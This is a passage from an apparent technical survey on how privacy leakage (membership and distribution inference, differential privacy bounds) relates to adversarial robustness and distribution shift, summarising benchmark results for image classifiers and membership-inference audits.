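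Revealing facts about a training population can also do harm. For example, a company might work out a competitor's best-selling products from the competitor's recommender system. *Distribution inference risks* (Hartmann, Meynent and colleagues, 2022) studies this separately as distribution inference, in which the attacker tries to learn a property of the training population, such as the share of women. It scores attackers by how much they improve on the best guess they could make without the model, so they get no credit for what they already knew.

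They also define distributional membership inference, in which the attacker tries to find out whether a particular person or organisation contributed data, knowing only roughly what that data would look like. For example, someone could estimate a neighbour's weight and blood pressure and use them to check whether the neighbour's daily measurements were in a database of cancer patients.

Some of this leakage is hard to avoid, because a model that correctly learns how features and labels are related in its training population will reveal something about that population. Hartmann and colleagues find that invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues tested on coloured digits, sometimes reduces the leak without making the model less useful. This is a more defensible version of the claim that causal models protect privacy, since a model that ignores a hospital's peculiarities will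 reveal less about which hospital's data it was trained on.

### What differential privacy still guarantees

For any attacker who tries to tell whether the training data included a given record, the definition of differential privacy implies two inequalities:

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate

1 − false positive rate ≤ e^ε × (1 − true positive rate)

Combining them gives

advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1)

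Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, prove a version that also covers a slightly weaker form of differential privacy. The limit is about 0.05 at ε = 0.1, 0.46 at ε = 1 and 0.99 at ε = 5. The earlier limit of Yeom and colleagues, e^ε − 1, rules out nothing when ε is above about 0.69, because it then exceeds 1.

Differential privacy also limits overfitting, because a large generalisation gap would let the loss attack succeed more often than differential privacy allows. With a maximum loss of 1 and ε = 0.1, the average generalisation gap can't exceed 0.05. This bound doesn't apply to the loss at a new hospital, so a differentially private model can still fail badly under shift.

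The limit also doesn't apply to the advantage when non-members come from a different distribution. The textbook classifier has ε = 0 because no patient's record affects it, so its limit is zero, yet the attacker who guesses from age has an advantage of 0.40. The proof by Yeom and colleagues swaps the attacker's new record with a training record, which leaves the probabilities unchanged only if both records come from the same distribution. Tople and colleagues still use this limit for shifted data, but their proof for any attacker compares a model trained with a record to one trained without it, which isn't the game they defined.

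Humphries and colleagues propose a game in which members and non-members come from different populations, but a record alone doesn't reveal whether it is a member. The developers secretly choose one of several hospitals at random and train on its patients. Non-members come from one of the other hospitals. An attacker who knows what each hospital's patients look like, but not which hospital the developers chose, can only guess who is a member without the model. With the model, the attacker may be able to work out which hospital they chose and label everyone who resembles its patients a member.

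Differential privacy gives little protection in this game, because it hides the effect of one record and here all n records carry evidence about which hospital was used. In the extreme case, where all patients at a hospital have identical records, replacing one hospital's data with another's changes all n records, and the factor e^ε becomes e^(nε). With 10,000 patients and ε = 0.01, that is e^100, which is too large to give a useful guarantee. A tighter bound may be possible for less extreme populations. Experiments by Humphries and colleagues confirm that attacks on real data do better when members and non-members come from different groups.

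The table compares the four games. In the second, a stricter game that Humphries and colleagues also analyse, the attacker knows every training record except one and has two candidates for that record.

| Where the non-members come from | Best advantage without the model | Does the limit from ε hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The training distribution | 0 | Yes |
| Two candidates, one of which a coin selects for training | 0 | Yes, even if the candidates come from different hospitals |
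| A different distribution that the attacker knows | Up to 1 | No |
| A different hospital from the one that the developers secretly chose | 0 | No, only the far weaker limit with nε |

Humphries and colleagues stress that none of this is a flaw in differential privacy, which limits only how much one patient's record adds to what an attacker can learn and isn't meant to hide facts about the population. In the game with a secret hospital, the attacker would identify the hospital just as easily without any one patient's record. The guarantee holds for every possible record, however unusual, so distribution shift doesn't weaken it.

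### Robust estimates and private ones

Another set of theorems does connect robustness with privacy, but with a different meaning of "robustness". These theorems concern estimators, which are procedures for computing a quantity such as an average from a sample. In *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues, 2022), an estimator is robust if it stays accurate after an adversary replaces a small fraction of the records with anything. The median is robust because moving it far requires changing many records, whereas the average is not, because a single extreme entry can move it anywhere.

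Dwork and Lei pointed out in 2009 that robustness resembles differential privacy, since both require that small changes to the data have small effects. It is straightforward to show that privacy implies some robustness. If a procedure is differentially private at level ε, replacing k records multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^(kε). Suppose a private estimator with ε = 0.1 gives a badly wrong answer 0.1% of the time. If an adversary replaces 10 records, the failure rate can rise to at most 0.27%, and with 50 records to about 15%. Private estimators are therefore robust to roughly 1/ε bad records. An estimator that almost never fails can tolerate far more. With the same ε, 10,000 records and a failure rate of one in a million, replacing 1% of the records would raise the failure rate to at most 2.2%.

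The reverse needs more work, because a robust estimator isn't automatically private. For example, the median is robust, but the median age of an odd number of patients is the exact age of one of them. *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) gives two reasons. Privacy has to hold for every possible data set, while robustness makes sense only when the genuine records come from a reasonably well-behaved distribution. Privacy also has to hide the effect of ordinary records, not just of outliers.

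Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2023), in *From Robustness to Privacy and Back*, convert any robust estimator into a private one. For each possible answer, their method finds the smallest number k of records that would have to change for the estimator to give that answer. It then chooses an answer at random, with probability proportional to e^(−kε/2).

Suppose the median age of 101 patients is 60, and 20 records would have to change to make it 70. With ε = 1, the method is about 22,000 times less likely to answer 70 than 60. Changing one record alters the number of edits needed to reach any answer by at most 1. This changes the probability of that answer by a factor of at most e^ε, so the method is differentially private. The method would also be private for an average, but it would be useless because changing a single record could produce almost any average, making nearly all answers about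 equally likely.

Asi and colleagues show that, for estimating a single number, the best possible private estimator has essentially the same error as the best possible estimator that is robust to an adversary corrupting about 1/ε records. An earlier method by Dwork and Lei gave errors about 1/ε times larger, or 10 times larger at ε = 0.1. For estimating d quantities, the proof does not rule out a difference of up to a factor of d.

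The conversion can also be impractically slow, because it has to consider every possible change to the data. Hopkins and colleagues found efficient versions for some problems, including estimating the mean and covariance of a high-dimensional normal distribution. They believe the equivalence holds for sufficiently well-behaved problems, and they describe others in which an optimal robust estimator doesn't lead to an optimal private one. Statisticians now use the results in both directions. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) uses one direction to build private estimators and the other to show that some private estimation problems are computationally hard.

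These results link privacy to security against data poisoning, because differential privacy limits what an adversary can do by replacing a small number of training records. But the theorems are about estimating quantities, not about neural networks in general, and they don't cover robustness to distribution shift. In the theorems, the adversary corrupts part of the training sample while the population to be estimated stays the same. Under distribution shift, the population changes after the training data is collected, and the training records can all be genuine.

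Robustness to changed records and robustness to distribution shift overlap only when a small share of the training data comes from the wrong population. Real shifts are usually much larger. Pneumonia appears in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH's, so making a sample of 10,000 with Mount Sinai's rate match the NIH's would require changing 3,300 records. Privacy at ε = 0.1 ensures robustness to changes in only about 10. An estimator could be both private and robust to changed records, correctly report that about a third of Mount Sinai's X-rays show pneumonia, and be wrong by 33 percentage points about the NIH's.

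## Experiments on natural shift and adversarial inputs in image models

The theorems about adversarial inputs mostly concern random noise and linear models, so they don't show whether a real image classifier that resists attacks also works well on photographs from a new source. Researchers have tested this mostly on two datasets. CIFAR-10 contains colour images, 32 pixels square, in 10 categories, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 categories. Other teams have built new test sets for both, with different images in matching categories.

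### Measuring resistance to attack

Clean accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on unaltered images from the original dataset. Robust accuracy is the share of images it classifies correctly under every change an attacker could make within a fixed limit. The usual limit lets the attacker change each colour value by at most 4 steps out of 255 on ImageNet and 8 on CIFAR-10. Experimenters can't try every permitted change, so they run the best attacks they have and count the images still classified correctly. These attacks may miss changes that would cause errors, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

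Many published defences looked more robust than they were. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020) set up a standard test that runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the model still classified correctly after the previous ones. One defence had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. The standard test reduced it to 18.5%, and repeating one of the four attacks from 30 random starting points reduced it to 7.4%.

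Certification gives a lower bound on the share of images for which a classifier is robust, by proving that no permitted change to a given image can alter the classifier's answer. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) applied it to small, ordinarily trained classifiers and to changes such as shearing (slanting the image). For one classifier, the procedure proved the answers safe on 76 of 100 images at one level of shear, but on only 4 at twice that level. It had a 20-minute time limit, so some of the other 96 images may also be safe.

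### Training on noise and training on attacks

If errors in random noise and adversarial examples have the same origin, as the noise theorem suggests, training against one should help against the other. Ford and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by comparing three versions of one network, one with ordinary training, one trained on images with added random noise, and one with adversarial training. They measured accuracy on 15 simulated corruptions, including noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity.

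Adversarial training and training on noise raised the network's average accuracy across the corruptions by similar amounts. Adversarial training helped more with blur, while noise training helped more with noise. But both made the network much worse at fog and low contrast. On the most severe loss of contrast, the adversarially trained network was right 55.3% of the time, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary network. The noise-trained network also resisted attacks somewhat better than the ordinary one.

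Noise training also had mixed effects on ImageNet, raising accuracy in Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5% but lowering accuracy in fog from 60.0% to 54.0%. No suitable adversarially trained ImageNet network was available for comparison.

The improvement on noisy images was also fragile. On the most severe Gaussian noise, the noise-trained ImageNet network scored 57% when the experimenters added the noise directly, but 10% on the published version of the same test, which stores its images as compressed files. A person can hardly see the difference. Training had protected the network almost only against the exact shift it was trained on, and routine image compression undid most of the benefit.

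The link with noise is useful for screening defences. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that other researchers had already broken, and found that none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. These defences had only hidden the information that attackers use to calculate their changes. Testing in noise takes much less computation than a thorough attack, so a defence that does not improve accuracy in noise deserves suspicion.

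### Why accuracy has to be controlled for

Simulated corruptions are convenient, but photographs from a new source usually differ from the training images in ways that nobody designed. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) distinguishes synthetic shifts, in which experimenters modify existing images, from natural shifts, which use only unmodified images. Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 conditions. One natural test set, ImageNetV2, came from an attempt to repeat ImageNet's original collection process as closely as possible.

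Comparing accuracy on the new images is not enough to tell which model is more robust. Taori and colleagues give the example of a model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher score on the new images, but only because it was better to begin with. They define effective robustness as

accuracy on the new images − β(accuracy on the original images)

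where β is the accuracy on the new images that one would expect from an ordinary model with the same original accuracy. They estimate β by fitting a line through 78 classifiers with no special training for robustness. Suppose ordinary models that score 80% on the original images typically score 68% on the new ones, and those that score 90% typically score 80%. The first model then has an effective robustness of +7 points and the second −4.

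A treatment could raise a model's effective robustness by making it less accurate on the original images. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the new images that the treatment causes. A useful treatment should improve both measures.

Hardly any training method made models more robust to natural shift than their accuracy on the original images predicted. For ordinary models, a straight line relating accuracy on the original images to accuracy on ImageNetV2 explained almost all of the variation (r² = 1.00), and most models with special training for robustness fell close to the same line. The strong correlation that Ren and colleagues found for hard natural photographs is therefore typical of natural shifts. Training on much more data was the main exception, but its gains were small and inconsistent. The most accurate such model, trained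 with 300 million extra images, reduced the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5.

Robustness to synthetic changes was a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones. Among the models with special training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to simulated corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks.

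Adversarial training helped with one kind of natural shift, small changes between neighbouring frames of a video. The adversarially trained models were more accurate under this shift than ordinary models of equally low standard accuracy, with an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of videos and 4.9 on another. But for ResNet-50, relative robustness averaged −8.5 and −0.7 points, meaning that the same network was on average more accurate on the videos without adversarial training.

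### The trade-off in newer networks

The networks in that study date from 2020 or earlier. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, using a benchmark called ARES-Bench with 55 ImageNet models, including newer designs. They trained several designs both ordinarily and adversarially, which let them compare the two kinds of training on the same design. Their best adversarially trained network reached 62.3% robust accuracy, against 49.6% for the best earlier model in the comparison.

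Liu and colleagues concluded that adversarial and natural robustness have an "inherent" trade-off within a model design, since adversarial training lowered accuracy on most of the shifted test sets. But they compared raw accuracies, and adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy. The table shows one of their designs, ConvNeXt-L, and an ordinarily trained ResNet-152 with almost the same clean accuracy as the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L. Figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

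| Test images | ConvNeXt-L, ordinary training | ConvNeXt-L, adversarial training | ResNet-152, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet | 84.3 | 78.1 | 78.2 |
| Objects with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints | 27.1 | 17.7 | 20.0 |
| Objects from viewpoints chosen to fool a classifier | 22.0 | 12.8 | 14.8 |
| Natural photographs that an older network got wrong | 41.3 | 14.1 | 6.4 |
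| Art, cartoons and other renditions | 53.5 | 59.4 | 40.5 |
| Black-and-white sketches | 40.1 | 45.1 | 27.9 |

The first two columns show a trade-off for a developer choosing how to train a ConvNeXt-L. The adversarially trained model scores 9 points lower on the random backgrounds and 27 lower on the hard photographs, but 5 or 6 points higher on art and sketches.

The comparison with the ResNet-152 suggests that much of the loss is what lower clean accuracy would normally cause. At equal clean accuracy, the adversarially trained model is only about 2 points worse on unusual backgrounds and viewpoints, and it is far better on art and sketches. Its lead on the hard photographs may come from how they were selected, since the collectors chose images that a ResNet-50, a smaller network in the same family as the ResNet-152, had misclassified. An ordinary vision transformer, ViT-B, isn't disadvantaged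 in this way, and it scores 11.4% on those photographs, compared with 10.5% for an adversarially trained ConvNeXt-S with about the same clean accuracy. These matched pairs differ in design as well as training, so they are weaker evidence than a fitted line through many models, but they agree with Taori and colleagues' results.

The gains on art and sketches are probably real. Taori and colleagues also found an adversarially trained model that did well on art and cartoons, with an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7. Liu and colleagues attribute such gains to adversarially trained networks relying more on shape, which a drawing can preserve without the original colour and texture.

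Training on more varied data improved natural robustness more reliably than adversarial training did. Pretraining on a dataset with about 21,000 categories raised the average score of the transformer ViT-L across all test sets from 35.4% to 57.4%. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) reports that researchers have traced the unusual robustness of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, mainly to the diversity of its training data.

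### What happens during fine-tuning

Developers now seldom train an image classifier from scratch. They usually fine-tune a network that has already learned from a large collection of images, training it further on a smaller set for their own task. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) tracked 231 models through fine-tuning. They always started from the same transformer, trained on 14 million images, and varied the task and the fine-tuning method. Some methods update every parameter and others only a small selection.

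Earlier benchmarks compared finished models, but Li and colleagues measured each model repeatedly during training, every 50 steps at first. On a task with 256 kinds of object, accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 steps. Robust accuracy rose with it to about 25% by step 400, then fell to about 10%, even though the attacker could change each colour value by at most 1/255 of its range. The same rise and fall appeared across the methods. On harder tasks, such as telling 200 species of bird apart, most of the fall came while the model was gaining its last 10 points of accuracy. They suggest that the network first adapts what it has already learned, then picks up weak patterns that predict the label but are easy for an attacker to change.

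To test accuracy under natural shift, Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on one style of image, such as clip art or photographs, and tested them on the other styles. Here, by contrast, accuracy on the unseen styles rose and then levelled off close to, but below, accuracy on the familiar style. Both declined slightly at the end.

They conclude that the two kinds of robustness have different mechanisms. That is plausible, but they used five data sets for the attacks and a sixth for the shifts, so they didn't compare the two on the same fine-tuned models. They also didn't test any adversarially trained models. The result does show that a developer who stops training when accuracy on new styles levels off can't assume that resistance to attack has levelled off too.

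### Shifts that come in degrees

Most natural test sets have a single level of difficulty, whereas real conditions vary by degrees. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, generated images in which the shift increases gradually, such as from light to heavy snow. For each object category and kind of shift, they trained a small add-on to an image generator that adds, for example, more snow as its strength is increased. They switched it off during the early steps of generation, which determine the picture's layout, so the object keeps its shape. The published set has 14 shifts at five levels.

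Dünkel and colleagues measure a classifier's failure point, the lowest level of a shift, such as snow, at which it gets a particular image wrong. An average over all levels would hide the difference between a classifier that fails in any snow and one that fails only when snow nearly covers the object. Across more than 40 classifiers, they found that rankings changed with the kind of shift and with its severity. So the best classifier for a place with light snow might not be the best for a place with heavy snow.

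Unlike photographs, images generated at high strength sometimes don't contain the object at all, and a classifier shouldn't be penalized for failing to recognize it. An earlier filter removed 90% of these images but also 36% of the valid ones, and it tended to discard difficult images, which made classifiers look better than they were. Dünkel and colleagues' filter removes 88% of the bad images and 12% of the valid ones. The remaining bad images probably make classifiers look slightly worse than they are.

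### Whether a model gives warning

Amodei and colleagues asked for systems that perform well and also signal when they are performing badly. Adversarial training, which can make classifiers harder to fool with altered images, seems to hurt that second ability in some cases. Croce and colleagues showed CIFAR-10 classifiers images that belonged to none of their categories, such as photographs of house numbers, and checked whether the classifiers' confidence dropped. For many of the models trained against small changes to every pixel, confidence was a less reliable warning than it was for an ordinary model. Models trained against changes of limited total size (ℓ₂) did about as well as an ordinary model.

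Other methods estimate accuracy for a whole batch of new, unlabelled images. One measures how often pairs of models agree, on the assumption that models which agree less on the new images are also less accurate on them. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 10 such methods on 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted data sets. Each method ranked the models on a data set without seeing its labels, and the researchers compared that ranking with the ranking by actual accuracy. A rank correlation of 1 is a perfect ranking, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value means the method tends to rank worse models higher. They counted a method as effective if its correlation was above 0.7.

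Nine of the 10 methods were effective on simulated corruptions of CIFAR-10, and four on the most severe corruptions of ImageNet. Yu and colleagues conclude that the methods work on synthetic shifts and generally fail on natural ones. Their results are more mixed, with five methods effective on ImageNetV2 and nine on a set of photographs with changed backgrounds.

The methods did poorly on medical images. On tissue slides from different hospitals, only two methods were effective, and the agreement method, one of the best overall, had a correlation of −0.64. On chest X-rays, where the test group was women who were ill, one method was effective and six had negative correlations. A hospital that used one of those six to choose a classifier would probably have picked a bad one.

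Spurious features seem to explain many of the failures. In one data set of faces, most of the blond people in the training images are women, so models learn to associate blond hair with women and confidently misclassify blond men. Most of the methods treat confidence or a related measure as a sign of accuracy, so confident mistakes make them overestimate accuracy. Five of the methods worked fairly well when Yu and colleagues tested them on subgroups without a strong spurious correlation.

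### Attacking images from a new source

The experiments so far test natural shift and attack separately. A deployed classifier may face both, because an attacker can start from an image that is already unfamiliar to the classifier. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested how well defences hold up in that case, using 706 models that all had some defence against adversarial inputs. Of these, 187 came from published work, and the team trained the rest.

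The experiments used 23 shifts: 15 simulated corruptions and four natural variants each of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The attacker computed a new alteration for each shifted image, of the same kind and size as those used in training, so only the source or quality of the images changed. A separate test kept the original images and used six types of attack that the models hadn't been trained against. The table gives the average fall in robust accuracy in percentage points.

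| Training images and limit on the attacker | Fall when the images change | Fall when the attack changes | Predicted ceiling when the images change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, limit on each pixel (ℓ∞) | 18 | 18 | 66% |
| CIFAR-10, limit on total length (ℓ₂) | 20 | 42 | 71% |
| ImageNet, limit on each pixel (ℓ∞) | 27 | 22 | 43% |

The defences still worked on the shifted images, but less well. The best CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy fell from 70.7% on the original images to 44.4% on the shifted ones. Part of that fall was unavoidable, because the model's accuracy without any attack also fell, from 93.2% to 76.0%, and an image it already gets wrong can't count as robust. The defence itself also became less effective, since the share of correctly classified images that stayed correct under attack fell from about 76% to about 58%.

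Li and colleagues stress that the models with the highest robust accuracy lost the most percentage points, and they describe diminishing returns. Proportionally, though, the stronger models held up about as well as the weaker ones. The best model kept 63% of its robust accuracy when the images changed, while the weakest model in their main comparison kept 58%, falling from 43.3% to 25.3%.

For most shifts, robust accuracy on the original images linearly predicted robust accuracy on the shifted ones, with an r² above 0.9. The ceilings in the last column come from extending that line to a hypothetical model with perfect robust accuracy on the original images. For fog on ImageNet the slope was about 0.1, so a ten-point gain on clear images came with a gain of about one point in fog. The ceilings assume that the line continues far beyond any existing model. They are a reason to doubt that current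 methods will be enough, but they don't limit what a new kind of training could achieve.

Some models also fell far below the line. One well-known method lost 46 points of robust accuracy when the images contained Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9, and dropped from 22nd to 57th place in a ranking that averages results across changed images and changed attacks. The standard test alone would not have revealed these drops.

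CARD-Deck gives the clearest evidence that a model can be robust to distribution shift without being robust to adversarial inputs. It ranked first on RobustBench for simulated corruptions of CIFAR-10. It scored 96.5% on the original images and 83.5% on the shifted ones, better than any of the defended models in the main comparison. Under adversarial attack, its accuracy was 1.0% on the original images and 0.5% on the shifted ones.

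Croce and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 models with higher robust accuracy also tended to have higher accuracy on shifted images without an attack. Li and colleagues tested many more models and found no evident correlation between the two on CIFAR-10 and only a weak one on ImageNet. They attribute this to differences in how much ordinary accuracy each method loses in gaining robustness. They note on the benchmark's website that the earlier evidence for a linear relationship came from 39 models of similar design and three shifts.

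### Agreement and disagreement with the proofs

Experiments support the noise theorem for Gaussian noise, the only shift it covers. Training on noise made networks harder to attack, adversarial training made them perform better in noise, and defences that only appeared to work helped with neither. For other shifts, the link between robustness to the shift and robustness to attack is unreliable.

The theory of the trade-off is harder to judge. Adversarially trained models do comparatively well on sketches, which have no colour or natural background. They should do badly if adversarial training mainly made real networks rely more on spurious features, as it can in Moayeri and colleagues' linear model. Wang and colleagues' result allows for the good performance if shape is easier to read than texture, but nobody has measured whether it is in ImageNet photographs. The theory is therefore compatible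 with the sketch results but did not predict them.

The 706 models kept much of their defence against adversarial inputs on photographs from new sources. These photographs lie far outside the small distances that the guarantee from distributionally robust optimisation covers, so a developer who relied only on that guarantee would underestimate the defence.

The biggest gap between theory and measurement is the straight-line relationship between models' accuracy on the original images and on the new ones. Ben-David and colleagues' bound doesn't imply that hundreds of different networks should lose accuracy in such a regular way. The regularity is useful because once a developer has measured a few models' accuracy on labeled new images, they can predict how the others will do from their accuracy on the original images. But it has only been observed in the models and shifts that people have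 tested, so a hospital with a new kind of scanner can't be sure that its images follow the line until someone labels some of them.

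## Experiments on membership inference when the data change

The experiments on image models measured accuracy and resistance to attack on new data, but not whether a model that stays accurate on new data also reveals less about its training records. In addition to proving theorems, Tople and colleagues tested this by attacking ordinary neural networks and causal models, which predict a label using only its direct causes.

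### Neural networks and causal models

The causal relationships in real data are uncertain, so they generated records from four published Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a set of variables, such as a patient's symptoms and test results, with arrows from causes to effects. For each variable, a table gives the probability of every value under each combination of its causes' values. One of the four networks, Child, has 20 variables, and the models had to predict an X-ray report with five possible values.

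The causal model estimated the label from its causes alone, while a neural network with three hidden layers used all the variables except the label. The team trained both on 60% of the records and used the other 40% as non-members from the same distribution. For a second set of non-members, the team redrew the probabilities in the Bayesian network at random, keeping only the relation between the label and its causes. They meant this to be an extreme shift.

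The attacker was a small neural network that took the target model's confidence in each possible label as input and predicted whether the record was in the training data. Random guessing would score 50%. The attacker was trained on some of the true members, so the results are an upper limit on what an outsider could do with this attack. The table gives its accuracy for Child.

| Non-members | Attack on the neural network | Attack on the causal model |
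|---|---|---|
| Same distribution, small samples | Over 60% | Slightly above 50% |
| Same distribution, more than 10,000 records | 50% | 50% |
| Changed distribution, 50,000 records | About 80% | Below 60% |

With more than 100,000 records, attack accuracy against the causal model fell to 50% even under the changed distribution, while accuracy against the neural network kept rising as the sample grew. The other three Bayesian networks gave similar results. Under milder shifts, where the team added a little random noise to the original probabilities instead of redrawing them, attack accuracy also rose sharply against the neural network but stayed near 50% against the causal model.

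Developers who misidentify the causes lose some of this protection. In a smaller Bayesian network whose label has two causes, the attack scored 50% against the true causal model. It scored 52% when the model also used one variable that was not a cause, 61% with two such variables, and 76% against the neural network. Adding these variables also reduced the causal model's own accuracy from 79% to 69%.

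Tople and colleagues repeated the comparison on the coloured digits dataset from Arjovsky and colleagues, in which colour predicts the label in the training data but is misleading in the test data. They used invariant risk minimisation as the causal method. The attack was 53% accurate against it and 66% accurate against empirical risk minimisation.

### What the attack recognised

The first two columns of results suggest that nearly all of the 80% attack accuracy comes from the difference between the members' and non-members' populations, not from a serious leak. Once the neural network had learned from more than 10,000 records, the attacker could not tell its training records from other records of the same distribution. The members were the same in both tests, and only the non-members differed. Most of the advantage in the earlier example of a classifier at two hospitals also came from a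 difference between populations.

The attack got stronger as the number of training records grew, which also fits this explanation. An attack that detects individual records should get weaker, because each record usually has less influence on the model when there are more of them. With a larger sample, the network probably learned the correlations in its training population more precisely, which made its confidence on records from another population easier to recognise.

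Beyond about 10,000 records, the neural network and the causal model for Child lost the same amount of accuracy under the shift, yet the attack did much better against the neural network. Loss of accuracy alone therefore does not explain the attack's success. A likely reason is that the network's confidence depends on all 19 other variables, and the shift changed how those variables occur together. The causal model's confidence depends only on the label's causes, so it carries less information about which population a record came from.

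For the coloured digits, an attacker can do better without the model. The colour matches the label on 85% of the training images and 10% of the test images. An attacker who knows the label and guesses "member" whenever the colour matches has a true positive rate of 0.85 and a false positive rate of 0.10. This gives an accuracy of 87.5%, compared with 66% for the attack that queried the model.

Humphries and colleagues ran a similar comparison on real records. They divided records from the 1994 US census into two clusters of dissimilar people, trained a model on 10,000 people from one cluster and used 10,000 from the other as non-members. Then they pooled the two groups, split them at random and repeated the training and the attack. Standard attacks did much better on the clusters than on the random split, and in some cases they identified members perfectly, even against models trained with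 differential privacy. Attacks also improved when the members were patients from one Texas health region and the non-members came from the others.

Humphries and colleagues conclude that earlier tests underestimated attackers. They are right if the harm is revealing that someone belongs to the group whose data trained the model. But the attacks' extra success in the clustered version is not evidence that the model memorized particular people's records, because the attacks had no special access to those records.

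### Rotated images and stable features

Mahajan and colleagues tested whether methods designed to cope with distribution shift reduce membership leaks when the true causes are unknown. They trained models on images of handwritten digits and clothing rotated by 15° to 75°, then tested them on images at 0° and 90°, which also served as the non-members. The attacker guessed membership from the loss alone.

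Two of the methods train a network to give the same representation to pairs of images rotated by different angles. Perfect-Match pairs rotated copies of the same original, such as one handwritten 7. This trains the network to ignore the angle, but it requires knowing which images share an original, so it is an ideal rather than a practical method. Random-Match pairs any two images with the same label, such as two different people's 7s. The other methods include invariant risk minimisation and empirical risk minimisation.

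The team measured how well a network had learned stable features by checking whether it represented an image as more similar to a rotated copy of itself than to other images. Perfect-Match did best on this measure and also had the highest accuracy on the unseen angles and the lowest attack accuracy.

Random-Match is the counterexample, because it was more accurate on the unseen angles than invariant risk minimisation but the attack on it was more successful. It resembles model B in the earlier theoretical example, which was more accurate than model A on new records but easier to attack. The measure of stable features was a better guide to the attack's success than accuracy was, since ranking the methods by that measure gave the same order as ranking them by the attack's results.

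A synthetic data set with one stable and one spurious feature gave the same ordering. Under a mild shift, the spurious feature was still fairly reliable, so an ordinarily trained model was more accurate than one that could use only the stable feature. However, the attack was more successful against the ordinarily trained model. A developer who chose the model with the best accuracy on mildly shifted data would have chosen one of the models that leaked more membership information.

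The results were less clear on chest X-rays. The team trained pneumonia classifiers on two of three public collections and tested them on the one left out. For two of the three test collections, methods that lost more accuracy were also easier to attack. For the other, one method lost more accuracy than another but was about as easy to attack. Nobody knows the stable features of an X-ray well enough to measure them, so this experiment could not test whether those features explain the attack's success.

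Mahajan and colleagues explain the link by the fact that a model that uses stable features has similar losses on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. They propose using membership inference to measure how stable a model's features are. This is sensible, but it implies that the attack is sensitive to the change in population. Perfect-Match may have hidden an image's rotation rather than its membership in the training data. To separate the two, the experiment would also need non-members at the training angles.

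Another of their experiments supports this interpretation. An attacker who saw only a classifier's outputs tried to guess which of the three collections an X-ray came from. The attacker scored between 57% and 68%, depending on the training method, compared with 33% for random guessing.

### Leaks about the input

Mahajan and colleagues also tested attribute inference, in which an attacker tries to learn a property of an input from the model's output. They added colour to 70% of the rotated digits, and the attacker had to guess whether an image was coloured. They then changed the colours at random to measure how much each model relied on colour. All figures in the table are percentages.

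| Training method | Accuracy on unseen angles | Accuracy after changing the colours | Attacker's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical risk minimisation | 95.2 | 25.3 | 97.7 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 95.4 | 25.4 | 97.9 |
| Random-Match | 96.8 | 28.9 | 83.0 |
| Perfect-Match | 95.7 | 93.4 | 69.9 |

Always answering "coloured" would score about 70%, so the attacker apparently learned nothing about colour from Perfect-Match. Accuracy on unseen angles was nearly the same for all four methods, but accuracy after the colours changed distinguished Perfect-Match from the rest. Robustness to a shift in colour thus accompanied privacy about colour, because a model that ignores colour can't reveal it. This reasoning doesn't extend to a person's presence in the training data, which no input feature records.

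### Comparison with differentially private training

Mahajan and colleagues also trained Perfect-Match and ordinary models with differential privacy, at values of ε between 1 and 10, and compared them with versions trained without noise. On digits, the attack did about as badly against Perfect-Match without noise as against Perfect-Match with ε at 5 or 10. Against ordinary models, the attack did substantially better without noise than at any tested ε. At equal ε, Perfect-Match was consistently more accurate than ordinary training, and on clothing the difference was large at the higher values of ε.

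The gain in accuracy at equal ε doesn't depend on the attack, so it is the more reliable result. The similar attack scores don't show that stable features can replace noise. Mahajan and colleagues point out that Perfect-Match without noise has no guarantee for any individual record. The non-members also came from other angles, so the limit that ε places on an attacker's advantage didn't apply to these scores.

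### Attackers that never query the model

Auditors use membership inference to check what data large models were trained on. They usually can't retrain the model, so they take members from documents that were probably in the training data, such as old Wikipedia articles, and non-members from documents published after training ended. The two groups differ in topic and style, so an attack can score well by telling old documents from new ones.

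A blind baseline measures the size of this problem. It is a classifier trained to separate members from non-members using only the records, without querying the model. If both groups come from the same distribution, it should do no better than chance. *FiMMIA* (Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova, 2025) extended earlier work on text by Das and colleagues to images. Its baseline computes simple image statistics, such as texture, and feeds them to a small model. The table compares this baseline with the best published attacks on several benchmarks. The score is the probability of ranking a random member above a random non-member, so 50% is chance.

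| Benchmark | Best published attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA-24 (text) | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| WikiMIA-hard (text) | 64.0% | 57.7% |
| VL-MIA-Text, longer passages | 99.3% | 95.5% |
| VL-MIA-Flickr (images) | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| VL-MIA-DALL-E (images) | 84.0% | 99.9% |

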